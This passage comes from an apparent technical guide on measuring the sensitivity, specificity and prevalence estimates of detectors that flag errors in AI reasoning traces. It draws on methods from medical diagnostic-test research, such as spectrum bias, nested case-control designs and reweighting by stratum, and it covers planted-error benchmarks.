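Here *f* is the flagged share of *n* unlabelled traces, and *m* and *r* are the numbers of labelled traces with and without errors. Suppose the team estimated the detector's sensitivity and specificity on ProcessBench, then ran it on 10,000 of its own traces. The standard error of the estimated error rate is 1.1 percentage points, so a rough 95% interval runs from zero to 4.2%. Uncertainty about specificity accounts for 88% of the variance, and running the detector on more traces would barely narrow the interval.

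Edwards and colleagues' own example is no more precise. A rapid HIV test was positive for 5.3% of 225 pregnant participants in East Africa. The corrected estimate of prevalence was 2.4%, and its standard error was large, at 3.7 percentage points, because the estimate of specificity came from only 32 people.

The formula works much better when errors are common. Zhou and colleagues' detector flagged 37.2% of the reference answers in one benchmark and 31.4% in another. After measuring the detector's error rates on 200 hand-checked answers from each benchmark, they estimated that 37% of the answers in the first (interval 30% to 43%) and 27% in the second (21% to 33%) contained errors.

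Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest uses a language model to label a daily sample of posts. Their rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about 10% of the measured rate. The invented detector's false-alarm rate is 86% of its measured rate. They also estimate the model's error rates on a subsample of the same posts, so they don't have to assume that rates from another dataset still apply.

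Negative estimates occur in practice. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates fell below zero on a dataset where one of the judge's two accuracy rates was estimated from three labels. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and no correction can recover errors from zero flags. The paper also warns against mixing units. Its corrected rates are only rough illustrations because its sensitivity figure was for recurring failure patterns, while its flags were for single conversation turns.

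### When labelling a random sample is better

Language models that mark other models' answers as correct or incorrect are detectors too, and their raw scores have the same bias. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge that catches 70% of wrong answers and passes 90% of right ones. (They count "correct" as the positive verdict, so they call the 90% sensitivity.) The judge's raw score is 60% for a model whose true accuracy is 50%, and 84% for a model whose true accuracy is 90%. The two errors cancel out only when true accuracy is 75%.

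Lee and colleagues correct the score with the Rogan-Gladen formula and calculate a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both samples. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* reports that the normal-approximation interval Rogan and Gladen proposed performs poorly, so Lee and colleagues use a later version that adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count. In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels, these intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never did, except near the point where the judge's mistakes cancel out.

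They also give a formula for dividing the labelling effort. For the hypothetical detector, with 11.6% of traces flagged, it calls for nearly eight labelled error-free traces for every one with an error. ProcessBench, by contrast, has about half as many error-free solutions as erroneous ones.

A team that can afford human labels might do better to skip the detector and label a random sample of its own traces. Lee and colleagues work out when each approach is more precise for the same number of labels. For a detector with 90% sensitivity and specificity, the corrected estimate is more precise only if the true error rate is between about 17% and 83%, even with unlimited unlabelled traces. At a true error rate of 2%, labelling 3,400 random traces, as many as ProcessBench contains, would give a standard error of about 0.24 percentage points, against 1.1 for the corrected estimate above. Lee and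 colleagues also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone.

Prediction-powered inference combines the two approaches. It takes the flagged share among unlabelled traces and adjusts it by the average difference between labels and flags in a labelled sample. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples, this has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge. A refined version, PPI++, also adjusts how much weight the judge gets. On Chatbot Arena data with 40 to 50 labels per comparison, 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++. With Rogan-Gladen they were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which makes them nearly useless because a win rate can only lie between 0 and 1.

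Prediction-powered inference (PPI) requires the labelled sample to have the same base rate as the unlabelled traces. On ProcessBench, the invented detector flags 62.3% of solutions when 65.3% contain errors, so the basic adjustment adds about 3 percentage points. Applied to the system with 2% errors, it would raise a flagged share of 11.6% to an estimate of 14.7%. Lee and colleagues show that Rogan-Gladen remains unbiased when only the base rate changes. It is the better choice when the only labels come from elsewhere and there is good reason to think the detector's error rates still hold. With local labels, PPI++ is safer, although the detector adds little when errors are rare. By Chen and colleagues' formula, PPI++ would reduce variance by at most 12% in the system with 2% errors, compared with using human labels alone.

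### Comparing two models

Teams often want to know whether one model makes fewer errors than another. The detector's biases cancel out in this comparison only if it is equally accurate on both models' traces.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting for a judge's errors can make a comparison between models less accurate. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject benchmark. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind with one judge and 11.5 with the other. The Rogan-Gladen correction, using the same error rates for both models, widened those deficits to 33.0 and 21.8 points, and the confidence intervals excluded zero.

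Both judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's, with Youden's J at 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma and 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen. Since the correction divides by J, a low value magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. Estimating the rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but made the intervals too wide to be useful. With one judge, the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. PPI++ got the direction right but put Gemma's lead at about 14 points.

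Small samples can leave a result uncertain even when the correction moves it in the right direction. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the correction reduced a difference between two conditions from 11.3 points to 3.2, while the difference was 7.0 based on ratings from the study's main rater, a language model. With 48 labelled cases per condition, the interval around the corrected figure included zero.

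Fiedler recommends measuring sensitivity, specificity and J separately for each model, with confidence intervals, before using one set of error rates to correct the results for both. A shared correction can mislead even when these values are similar. On mathematics questions, the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance and the two models' true accuracies were within 0.3 points of each other, but the shared correction put Gemma 5.7 to 8.9 points behind.

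## Choose cases that match the intended use

A detector's sensitivity and specificity can change between settings because both are averages over the cases it is applied to. Suppose a detector catches 90% of easy errors and 40% of hard ones. If 80% of the errors in a study are easy, its sensitivity is 80%. If only 20% are easy, the same detector's sensitivity is 50%.

Specificity also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose the detector clears 98% of correct solutions that take a familiar route and 80% of those that take an unusual one. Its specificity is 94.4% when 80% of correct solutions take the familiar route and 83.6% when only 20% do. At a base rate of 2%, the first mixes of errors and of correct solutions together give a PPV of about 23%, and the second mixes give 6%.

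A study's accuracy figures can be misleading if its case mix (the make-up of its cases) differs from that of the intended use. Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias.

### Why accuracy depends on the cases

Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain the mechanism with diseases that doctors define by a cut-off, such as diabetes. A slightly inaccurate glucose test rarely misclassifies someone whose true level is far from the cut-off. Most mistakes involve people close to it, so accuracy depends on how many such people the study includes.

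A simulation compared two populations in which 20% of people had the disease. In one, the underlying values formed a single bell curve, with many people near the cut-off, and the test had 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity. In the other, the values formed two well-separated groups, and the same test had 98% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The second pattern can arise when researchers recruit patients from a hospital and healthy people from the community.

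Petraco, Dehbi and colleagues ran a similar simulation for an imaginary rapid cholesterol test in *Effects of disease severity distribution on the performance of quantitative diagnostic methods* (2018). The test was 95% accurate in a validation study that mixed healthy volunteers with patients from specialist clinics. In primary care, where most people had intermediate cholesterol levels, accuracy fell to 83% and the positive likelihood ratio from 23.75 to 4.4. The test's measurement error was practically identical in both groups.

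Reasoning errors have no measured cut-off, but some are much harder to detect than others. Pandit and colleagues describe a solution in which Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim and proved it for only one input. The open model Seed-OSS-36B, acting as the critic, accepted the step without mentioning the gap. A critic that would catch 84 written as 69 may well miss this kind of error.

Correct reasoning can also look wrong. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, found that a small critic, Qwen3-8B, sometimes treated superficial stylistic details as errors. In one case it rejected a correct calculation of a rectangle's area after questioning which side was the length.

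Detours are another source of false alarms. Models that reason at length often try an idea, abandon it and return to an earlier point. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, report that a PRM that saw only the steps so far misplaced the first error in 37.6% of cases. Letting it read the later steps reduced this to 15.7%, and they attribute most of the improvement to the PRM no longer mistaking detours for errors. A benchmark of short, tidy solutions would contain few detours.

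A difference in base rate can be a sign that the case mix differs too. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, analysed 6,909 studies of medical tests. Within each meta-analysis, they compared the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence with the quarter with the lowest. The odds of detecting the disease were 1.47 times as high in the high-prevalence studies, and the odds of correctly clearing a healthy person were 0.47 times as high. A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity at low prevalence would therefore have about 85% sensitivity and 81% specificity at high prevalence.

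Prevalence doesn't directly change sensitivity or specificity, because sensitivity is calculated only from people with the disease and specificity only from people without it. Murad and colleagues suggest that prevalence is partly a proxy for severity, because a specialist clinic sees more patients with the disease and their disease is more advanced.

In mathematics, sensitivity seems to fall as errors become more common, the reverse of the medical pattern. In ProcessBench, the share of solutions with an error rises from 52% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K to 76% on Omni-MATH, one of its two Olympiad-level sets. Yet every detector that Zheng and colleagues tested located a smaller share of the first errors on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K. A likely reason is that hard problems lead to more errors and also make those errors harder to recognise. A team therefore can't use the medical results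 to predict whether its detector's sensitivity will rise or fall.

### How much study design has mattered in medicine

In *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) measured how strongly design choices were associated with reported accuracy. They collected 31 meta-analyses containing 487 studies and compared studies of the same test that differed in design. They used the relative diagnostic odds ratio, which is the diagnostic odds ratio in studies with a given design feature divided by the ratio in studies without it. A value above 1 means that studies with the feature reported higher accuracy.

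| Design feature | Studies with it | Relative diagnostic odds ratio (95% interval) | Rough equivalent for a detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases and healthy controls | 5 | 4.9 (0.6–37.3) | Glaring errors and textbook solutions |
| Nonconsecutive patients | 173 | 1.5 (1.0–2.1) | Traces that researchers picked out |
| Random sample of eligible patients | 17 | 1.7 (0.9–3.2) | Random sample of traces from use |
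| Retrospective data collection | 106 | 1.6 (1.1–2.2) | Old logs that someone kept for another purpose |
| More than one reference standard | 99 | 1.6 (0.9–2.9) | Experts label some traces and an answer key settles others |
| Threshold chosen after the results | 59 | 1.3 (0.8–1.9) | Threshold tuned on the test cases |
| Patients selected by referral for the test | 36 | 0.5 (0.3–0.9) | Traces that an earlier check could not settle |

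The 4.9 is the most striking figure but also one of the least certain. It comes from five studies in only two meta-analyses. Overestimation was severe in the one on a blood test for certain bacterial infections and much smaller in the one on a questionnaire about alcohol abuse.

A test whose true sensitivity and specificity are both 80% has a diagnostic odds ratio of 16. Multiplying that ratio by 4.9 would make both rates appear to be 90%. Using the lower end of the interval instead would make both appear to be 76%, and using the upper end would make both appear to be 96%. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a slight underestimate to a huge exaggeration. The mechanism is a better reason than the data to expect exaggeration, since severe cases are easier to detect and healthy people are less likely to have other conditions that trigger a false positive.

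The figures for nonconsecutive patients and retrospective data are smaller but better supported. By the same calculation, either would make the 80% test's rates appear to be about 83%. That difference could easily change which of two similar detectors appears better.

The ratio of 1.7 for random sampling is weak evidence that it exaggerates accuracy, which it should not do, because only 17 studies used it and the interval includes 1. The studies in the table may also differ in ways Rutjes and colleagues couldn't measure, partly because reporting was poor. They had to drop two of their 15 planned features for that reason, and only one of the 487 studies had all 13 remaining desirable features.

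Selecting patients by referral was associated with *lower* accuracy. Rutjes and colleagues speculate that doctors don't refer patients whose diagnosis is already obvious, or those who almost certainly don't have the disease, so the easy cases never reach the test. A detector could likewise be less accurate if it reads only work that has passed an earlier check. If unit tests have already caught the obvious mistakes in a coding agent's work, for example, an evaluation on unfiltered traces will overstate how many of the remaining errors the detector finds.

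### How far detectors fall between benchmarks

Skywork-PRM-7B, an open PRM from late 2024, has an F1 of 70.8% on GSM8K and 21.0% on Omni-MATH. Both of the rates used to calculate F1 are lower on Omni-MATH. The table compares it with four other detectors, using results from Zheng and colleagues and from Zhang, Jiao and colleagues.

| Detector | First errors located, GSM8K → Omni-MATH | Clean solutions passed, GSM8K → Omni-MATH | F1, GSM8K → Omni-MATH |
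|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 61.8% → 14.0% | 82.9% → 41.9% | 70.8% → 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 53.1% → 29.8% | 95.3% → 86.3% | 68.2% → 44.3% |
| o1-mini (critic) | 88.9% → 74.8% | 97.9% → 91.7% | 93.2% → 82.4% |
| GenPRM-7B | 61.4% → 68.8% | 92.7% → 79.7% | 73.7% → 73.8% |
| GPRM-14B | 62.3% → 72.5% | 93.4% → 78.3% | 74.7% → 75.3% |

The two sets differ in more than difficulty. Zheng and colleagues chose Skywork's threshold on GSM8K, which might have put Skywork at a disadvantage on other sets. When they chose the best threshold for Omni-MATH instead, F1 rose only to 23.1%, so the threshold explains about 2 points of the 50-point gap in F1.

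Solution length explains some of the extra false alarms on Omni-MATH. Clean solutions average 5.1 steps on GSM8K and 7.4 on Omni-MATH. If false alarms were independent across steps, the extra steps would lower the share of clean solutions that pass from 83% on GSM8K to about 76% on Omni-MATH, far above the actual 42%.

The sets also differ in which models wrote the solutions. Zheng and colleagues left the less accurate models out of the Olympiad-level sets, and four models that wrote 96 of the 207 erroneous GSM8K solutions wrote none of the Omni-MATH solutions. The detector therefore faced both harder problems and solutions from more accurate models.

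Training probably also matters. Zheng and colleagues suggest that PRMs trained on sampled completions generalise badly because their labels depend on the model that wrote the solutions, and because right answers on hard problems often follow from faulty steps. Their own PRM, trained on the human labels in PRM800K, fell much less than Skywork's.

Newer detectors show that this fall is avoidable. In the GPRM results from November 2026, GenPRM-7B and GPRM-14B each have about the same F1 on both sets. But both make a different mix of mistakes on the two sets, which F1 does not show. GenPRM-7B locates more of the errors on Omni-MATH, but its false-alarm rate on clean solutions rises from 7.3% to 20.3%. If only flags on the right step count as true positives, its positive likelihood ratio drops from 8.4 to 3.4. A team whose solutions rarely contain errors would notice the extra false alarms immediately.

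The second well-known drop is between benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, from Zhang and colleagues' study of lessons from PRM development, scores 78.3% on ProcessBench but 37.3% on the same task in Hard2Verify. Differences in case mix could explain much of this drop. Hard2Verify's problems are harder, and 78.5% of its cases are open-ended, compared with 10.3% in ProcessBench. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote Hard2Verify's solutions, whereas older open models wrote those in ProcessBench.

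But Hard2Verify's rule on missing justification also makes its target condition stricter. And Pandit and colleagues chose each PRM's threshold on 100 of the benchmark's own solutions, aiming for a balance across three tasks, so that threshold may not have been the best one for locating first errors.

The lower score is also imprecise. The published percentages for this PRM are consistent with a test in which it passed 10 of 18 clean solutions and located the error in 23 of 82 flawed ones. With so few clean solutions, a 95% interval for the share it passes runs from about 34% to 75%. The PRM clearly does worse on Hard2Verify, but these two scores don't show how much of the 41-point drop comes from harder cases.

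A comparison within one benchmark is more informative, because the annotators and their rules stay the same. Pandit and colleagues reported the accuracy of three critics separately for each model that wrote solutions. All three critics caught errors more easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of those models. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked as correct 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. Any description of the case mix should therefore include the source model, along with subject and difficulty.

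*AndroidFlux* (2026) reports an even wider spread for a detector that looks for the first error in the work of phone-operating agents. The detector reads screenshots and actions instead of written reasoning. Its sensitivity ranged from 37.8% for one source model to 70.1% for another, while its precision stayed between 80.0% and 94.9%. An average across the source models would be a poor guide to the detector's performance on the model a team uses.

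The Hard2Verify scores date from October 2025 and don't describe current frontier models, but detectors that do well on that benchmark still show weaknesses on harder material. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had 79.8% sensitivity and 88.1% specificity for whole solutions on Hard2Verify. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tested the same model on FirstProof-Eval and reported an AUROC of 0.68. The AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen flawed solution as more suspect than a randomly chosen sound one. A detector with the sensitivity and specificity measured on Hard2Verify would normally have an AUROC of at least 0.84.

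The task also made a large difference. When the model judged one specific proposed error at a time, its AUROC on FirstProof-Eval rose to 0.90, so differences in prompts and settings may explain some of the gap between the two benchmarks.

### Cases that researchers leave out

After researchers choose a source of cases, exclusions change the case mix. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three experts, added up to two more if the first three disagreed, and discarded the solution if no three of the five agreed. They discarded about 30% of solutions during annotation and acknowledge that these may involve particularly challenging problems.

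It is reasonable to exclude solutions whose labels experts can't agree on, because a detector's score on them would partly measure luck. But a detector in use will be run on such solutions, and the benchmark doesn't show how it handles them.

Discarding solutions could distort a detector's measured sensitivity. Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity on the solutions that remain, and the discarded ones contained 30% of all the errors. Its sensitivity over the full set would be 63% if it caught none of the errors in the discarded solutions, 78% if it caught half, and 93% if it caught them all. The true drop in sensitivity may be small, but readers can't tell from the published score.

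Pandit and colleagues also filtered their material. Three models each wrote one solution to each of 80 problems, and the researchers removed solutions with a few long, dense steps or degenerate output, leaving 200 of the 240. Real systems produce both kinds of solution, so a monitor has to check them too.

Excluding cases can make a detector look better or worse than it is. Rutjes and colleagues point out that early studies of a medical test may leave out complex patients, which raises the test's apparent accuracy. Other studies leave out clear-cut cases because the reference standard is expensive or invasive, which lowers apparent accuracy. Hard2Verify focuses on difficult problems, so its scores probably understate how well a detector would check school homework.

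When an evaluator can't avoid excluding cases, the report should give the number excluded at each stage, the reasons, and how the excluded cases differ from the rest in subject, length and source model. The evaluator should also run the detector on the excluded cases to see whether it flags them at a much higher or lower rate than the rest. Having more senior experts judge a random sample of the disputed solutions would resolve some of the uncertainty about them.

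### Take traces from the intended use

The most reliable remedy is to draw cases from the stream of traces that the detector will be used on. A detector team can take every eligible trace from a fixed period, much as medical researchers enrol patients consecutively, or take a random sample of those traces. The team should write the eligibility rule before looking at any traces, and the rule should cover awkward material such as truncated output, mixed languages and problems with no clear answer.

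A random sample spread over several weeks is often better than a consecutive run, since one afternoon's traces may come from a single user or batch job. Traces saved after a customer complained are a poor substitute because they over-represent errors obvious enough for the customer to notice. Errors planted in correct reasoning may also differ from natural errors, even when the problems are the same.

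If a detector will run after another check, the sample should pass through that check first. A team that used some traces to develop the detector's prompt needs different traces to test the detector. Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend separate groups of patients for developing and evaluating a test, both with a wide range of disease states.

The sample also goes out of date. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues cite research showing that detectors trained on older models' output generalise poorly to the output of newer ones. A team that replaces the model that generates its traces should therefore draw a new sample, even if its users and their questions are the same.

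### Nested sampling when errors are rare

Random sampling requires a lot of labelling when errors are rare. At a 2% error rate, a team would have to label about 5,000 traces to find 100 errors. Collecting errors from wherever they are plentiful and adding clean traces from elsewhere would reduce the labelling, but it would recreate the study of severe cases and healthy controls.

A nested case-control study avoids this by taking both groups from one defined population. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* (Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2008) tested the design on 1,295 consecutive patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg. All had received the reference standard, which found a clot in 289. The researchers kept those 289 and repeatedly drew random samples from the other 1,006.

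Because they knew what fraction of the patients without a clot they had drawn, they could weight each one to stand for the right number of people. If *a* is the number of true positives, *b* the number of false positives in the sample and *f* the fraction of controls drawn, then

PPV = a / (a + b/f).

For a common blood test, the positive predictive value (PPV) was 0.30 in the full group, and the median PPV across the samples was also 0.30. Smaller samples gave more variable results.

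For example, a team might have 10,000 labelled traces, 200 of which contain an error, and run an expensive critic on all 200 and on a random 800 of the 9,800 clean ones. If the critic flags 180 of the traces with errors and 80 of the clean ones, its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The unweighted PPV is 180/260, or 69%. But each sampled clean trace represents 12.25 clean traces in the full set, so the 80 false alarms represent 980, and the correct PPV is 180/1,160, or 15.5%.

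The nested design reduces the cost of running the index test, but it assumes that somebody has already applied the reference standard to everyone. For reasoning errors, expert labels usually cost much more than running the detector. The design is still useful if the detector is slow, or if labels for the whole stream will be available anyway, as they might be when every solution later goes through a formal proof checker.

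When labels are the main cost, a team can run the detector on everything and label random samples of the flagged and unflagged traces, again weighting by the fraction drawn. This works well for PPV but can give an unstable estimate of sensitivity. Suppose the detector flags 1,160 of the 10,000 traces, including 180 of the 200 errors, and the team labels 600 of the 8,840 unflagged ones. Each missed error found in that sample represents nearly 15. Even if the team knows about all 180 caught errors, its estimate of sensitivity will be 100% if it finds no missed errors, 92% if it finds one, and 86% if it finds two.

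### Report results by stratum and reweight them

A team that can't collect its own cases may be able to adapt someone else's results if they were reported separately for different kinds of case. Petraco and colleagues propose doing this for medical tests by calculating accuracy within narrow bands of the measured value, then averaging those accuracies, weighted by each band's share of the new population. In their simulation, two studies had overall accuracies of 95% and 83%, but their accuracy within each band was almost identical.

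For a detector, the bands, or strata, could be levels of difficulty, subjects, source models or ranges of length. The reweighted sensitivity is

Se = w₁Se₁ + w₂Se₂ + …

where each *w* is the share of *errors* in the intended use that fall in that stratum. For specificity, the weights are shares of the error-free traces. Shares of total traffic would give the wrong answer whenever error rates differ between strata.

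A hypothetical tutoring service uses Skywork-PRM-7B. Ninety per cent of its traces resemble GSM8K and have a 5% error rate, while the other 10% resemble Omni-MATH and have a 60% error rate. The Omni-MATH-like traces therefore contain 57% of the errors. Weighting the results by each group's share of errors suggests that the detector will locate 34% of first errors. Weighting by traffic would overstate this as 57%. Specificity, weighted by each group's share of error-free traces, is 81%.

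Reweighting works only if the cases within each stratum are alike in the benchmark and in the team's own use. "Olympiad problem" is too broad a stratum if the benchmark's solutions come from a 2024 open model and the team's from a current frontier model. Reweighting also can't supply results for kinds of cases the benchmark lacks, such as long traces full of abandoned attempts. A stratum with few cases gives a noisy estimate, and giving that stratum a large weight makes the total noisy too.

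The evaluator should choose the strata before seeing the results and define them by features that don't depend on the detector's verdict. Error type helps explain sensitivity, but clean traces have no error type, so strata for specificity must use other features, such as length or method. Medical reviews rarely report results this way. Of the 92 systematic reviews that Murad and colleagues analysed, 14 discussed the spectrum of patients as a possible influence on accuracy, and only seven broke down their results by prevalence.

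## Decide when planted errors are acceptable test cases

When errors are rare, finding enough of them in random traces takes a lot of labelling. Planting errors in correct reasoning takes much less work, and the team knows where each one is. OpenAI's researchers did this with code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), and their critic models caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. But a model's own mistakes may be harder or easier to find than planted ones.

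### How researchers plant errors

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* from fully correct solutions in PRM800K. They prompted GPT-4o to rewrite each solution to contain a particular kind of error, such as a contradiction between steps, a missing condition or a circular argument. An automatic filter removed badly structured output, and five volunteers checked 10% of the cases. The volunteers judged more than 92% of these edits correct and reasonable. If that rate holds for all 6,216 cases, up to about 500 have a faulty edit.

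The target condition is also unusual because Song and colleagues count redundant steps as errors, even though redundancy doesn't make a solution wrong. A detector that ignores harmless repetition therefore scores lower.

In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a more elaborate method for medical reasoning. For each correct chain, they mapped which evidence supported which conclusion and which steps mattered for safety. Language models then edited the chain at a chosen step in one of 14 specified ways, such as deleting a prerequisite, removing a safety check or changing a number. In one example, the edited chain cites a test result that is not in the case description, relies on it in later steps and still reaches the right diagnosis.

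Software compared the text before and after editing to confirm which steps had changed, and 86 physicians reviewed almost 15,000 candidates. The final test set pairs 6,500 edited chains with their correct originals. PRMs trained on reviewed chains caught 76.7% of the wrong steps and raised false alarms on 2.1% of clean chains, compared with 70.1% and 5.6% for PRMs trained on unreviewed chains.

Some researchers avoid using a model to write the errors. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) used a program to turn each of 720 correct solutions into four faulty versions with fixed text edits, such as replacing the answer with a close but wrong one everywhere it appeared. This keeps a model's writing style out of the errors, but swapping numbers can't produce a misapplied theorem. Another edit deletes the last quarter of the reasoning, which leaves a visible break in the text.

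### How this compares with medicine's two-group design

In medicine's two-group design, researchers recruit patients with the disease separately from healthy controls. This can exaggerate a test's accuracy, as Rutjes and colleagues' data on severe cases and healthy controls suggest. The groups may differ in age, other illnesses and where they came from, and a test can pick up any of these differences.

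Planting errors avoids much of this, because the flawed and clean versions come from the same solution. They share a subject and difficulty, so a detector can't do well just by flagging hard problems. The team can also produce as many examples as it needs of an error too rare to collect, such as a missed drug allergy.

The flawed cases may still be too obvious. In MedPRMBench, 97.3% of the edited test chains fall into the top two of four severity grades, and the average edited chain has 3.3 wrong steps out of 9.6. The controls may also be too clean. Song and colleagues kept only completely correct solutions and dropped low-quality ones, whereas correct solutions in real use include detours and clumsy notation that cause false alarms. As with ProcessBench, the researchers set the share of flawed cases, so the PPV doesn't apply to real use.

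A closer medical counterpart is a spiked sample, in which a laboratory adds a known amount of a substance to clean blood. Testing the sample shows whether an assay can detect the substance at all, but it doesn't measure the assay's sensitivity in patients.

### Scoring matched pairs

Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, tested 15 open-weight models on four sets of paired clinical notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. Each pair has a flawed note and a clean version that differs by one sentence, and the models judged each note without seeing the other version. The *both-correct rate* is the share of pairs in which a model flags the flawed note and clears the clean one.

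When each pair has one note with an error and one without, a model that flags every note has an F1 of 67% but a both-correct rate of zero, because it misclassifies every error-free note. Flipping a coin for each note would get both right in 25% of pairs. Thirteen of the 15 models averaged less than 25%, although F1 reached 80% in some runs. On the larger English set, the three models with the highest F1 had the three lowest both-correct rates.

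| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Both correct | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-32B | 69.4% | 51.4% | 28.0% | 0.21 |
| UltraMedical 70B | 47.0% | 73.5% | 25.7% | 0.21 |
| MedGemma 27B | 61.2% | 56.0% | 23.1% | 0.17 |
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% | 10.9% | 7.1% | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 94.2% | 7.2% | 4.6% | 0.01 |

It would be wrong to conclude that 13 models did worse than guessing. The 25% applies to a coin that flags half the notes. A coin that flags 94% of them gets both right in only 0.94 × 0.06 = 5.6% of pairs. A fairer comparison is with the share of pairs the model gets backwards, flagging the clean note and clearing the flawed one. On a set of complete pairs,

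both correct − both wrong = Se + Sp − 1.

Pairs where the model flags both notes add equally to its sensitivity and its false-alarm rate, so they cancel out. The right-hand side is Youden's J, which is zero for any model that guesses. By this measure, 12 of the 13 models did better than guessing, most only slightly.

The pairs also reveal a failure that can't be detected from single notes. When models flagged both notes of a pair in the larger English set, they cited the critical sentence in both notes in an average of 38% of those pairs. Judged on the flawed note alone, the model would appear to have found the error, since its verdict and location are both correct. Its response to the clean note shows that it objects to that sentence with or without the error.

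If a model's verdicts on the two notes in a pair were independent, the rate at which it judged both correctly would equal its sensitivity times its specificity. The actual rates averaged 73% of that product, probably because the two notes share nearly all their text and a model that flags one tends to flag the other. Evaluators should therefore count the pairs in which the model judges both notes correctly.

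These models had at most 70 billion parameters and no worked examples in their prompts, so the results are a poor guide to how well frontier critics perform. GPT-5 mini, the only proprietary model in the study, got both notes right in 42.3% of pairs on the one set it was tested on. The planted errors were also all substitutions, with no additions or omissions.

### Clues that editing leaves behind

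If a model changes one step but leaves the next one alone, the contradiction reveals the edit. The wording can also reveal it. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) prompted language models to insert errors and found that the models often announced the mistake or made an implausible one.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues looked for such clues in MedPRMBench. They trained a simple classifier on the word frequencies of single steps, without the question or the rest of the chain. Even with correct and wrong steps matched for length and position, it had an AUROC of 0.75, although it could not follow the medical argument. Some of that signal may be legitimate, since one of the 14 error types is an overconfident claim and certain words go with overconfidence.

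They also replaced every question with an unrelated one and reran the PRM they had trained on the benchmark's training set. About 97% of its step verdicts stayed the same. A detector that compared the reasoning with the patient's details should have changed far more of its verdicts. This PRM scores 86.6 on the benchmark, 11 points above the best prompted critic, and some of that lead probably comes from having learned what the planted errors look like.

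Zheng, Wang and colleagues argue that the PRM isn't just recognising corrupted machine text, because it caught 81% of errors in expert-written chains and 69% in model-written ones. The difference doesn't rule that out, because a model's edit might stand out more against an expert's prose.

Text-only classifiers are an easy check for any benchmark of this kind. *PARALLAX* (2026) uses one as a control for hallucination benchmarks. If the classifier scores well, a sophisticated detector with a similar score may also be relying on differences in wording.

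Prompts can also leak information. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a critic with a generic prompt caught 31% of planted omissions. With a prompt that listed the types of error, it caught 79%, and the false-alarm rate stayed at 20%. A prompt aimed at omissions raised detection to 90%, but the false-alarm rate rose to 50%. Listing error types is reasonable if the detector will use the same prompt in practice and the list suits the errors that occur there. If the list copies the benchmark's own categories, the score will probably be too high.

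### Sensitivity without false alarms

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran 11 AI reviewing systems on them. The best, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, including a deleted statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions.

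Litvak measured only sensitivity. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments and caught 71 planted errors, while Claude Opus 4.8 made 227 and caught 52. Litvak did not assess whether the remaining comments were false alarms or identified real flaws in the original papers. Systems that commented more tended to catch more errors, so part of GPT-5.5's lead may come from commenting more.

Running the systems on the unedited papers would have helped. If a system makes the same comment about the original, the planted error didn't prompt it. Experts would still have had to judge which comments on the originals were correct.

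The 71% sensitivity also depends on how hard Litvak made the errors to detect. The models caught the first batch too easily, so Litvak replaced it with subtler errors, often made by deleting text. Someone who can keep adjusting the difficulty can produce almost any sensitivity. The mix of inserted mistakes and omissions also affects the result, and Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows the real mix.

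### Do results carry over to natural errors?

In *Mycelium*, a study of hallucination benchmarks, Belikova and Rykov (2026) distinguish natural errors from synthetic ones and describe a middle category, in which researchers provoke genuine errors, for example by withholding information the model needs. They warn that performance on synthetic errors may not transfer to natural ones, but they base this on how the benchmarks are built rather than on an experiment.

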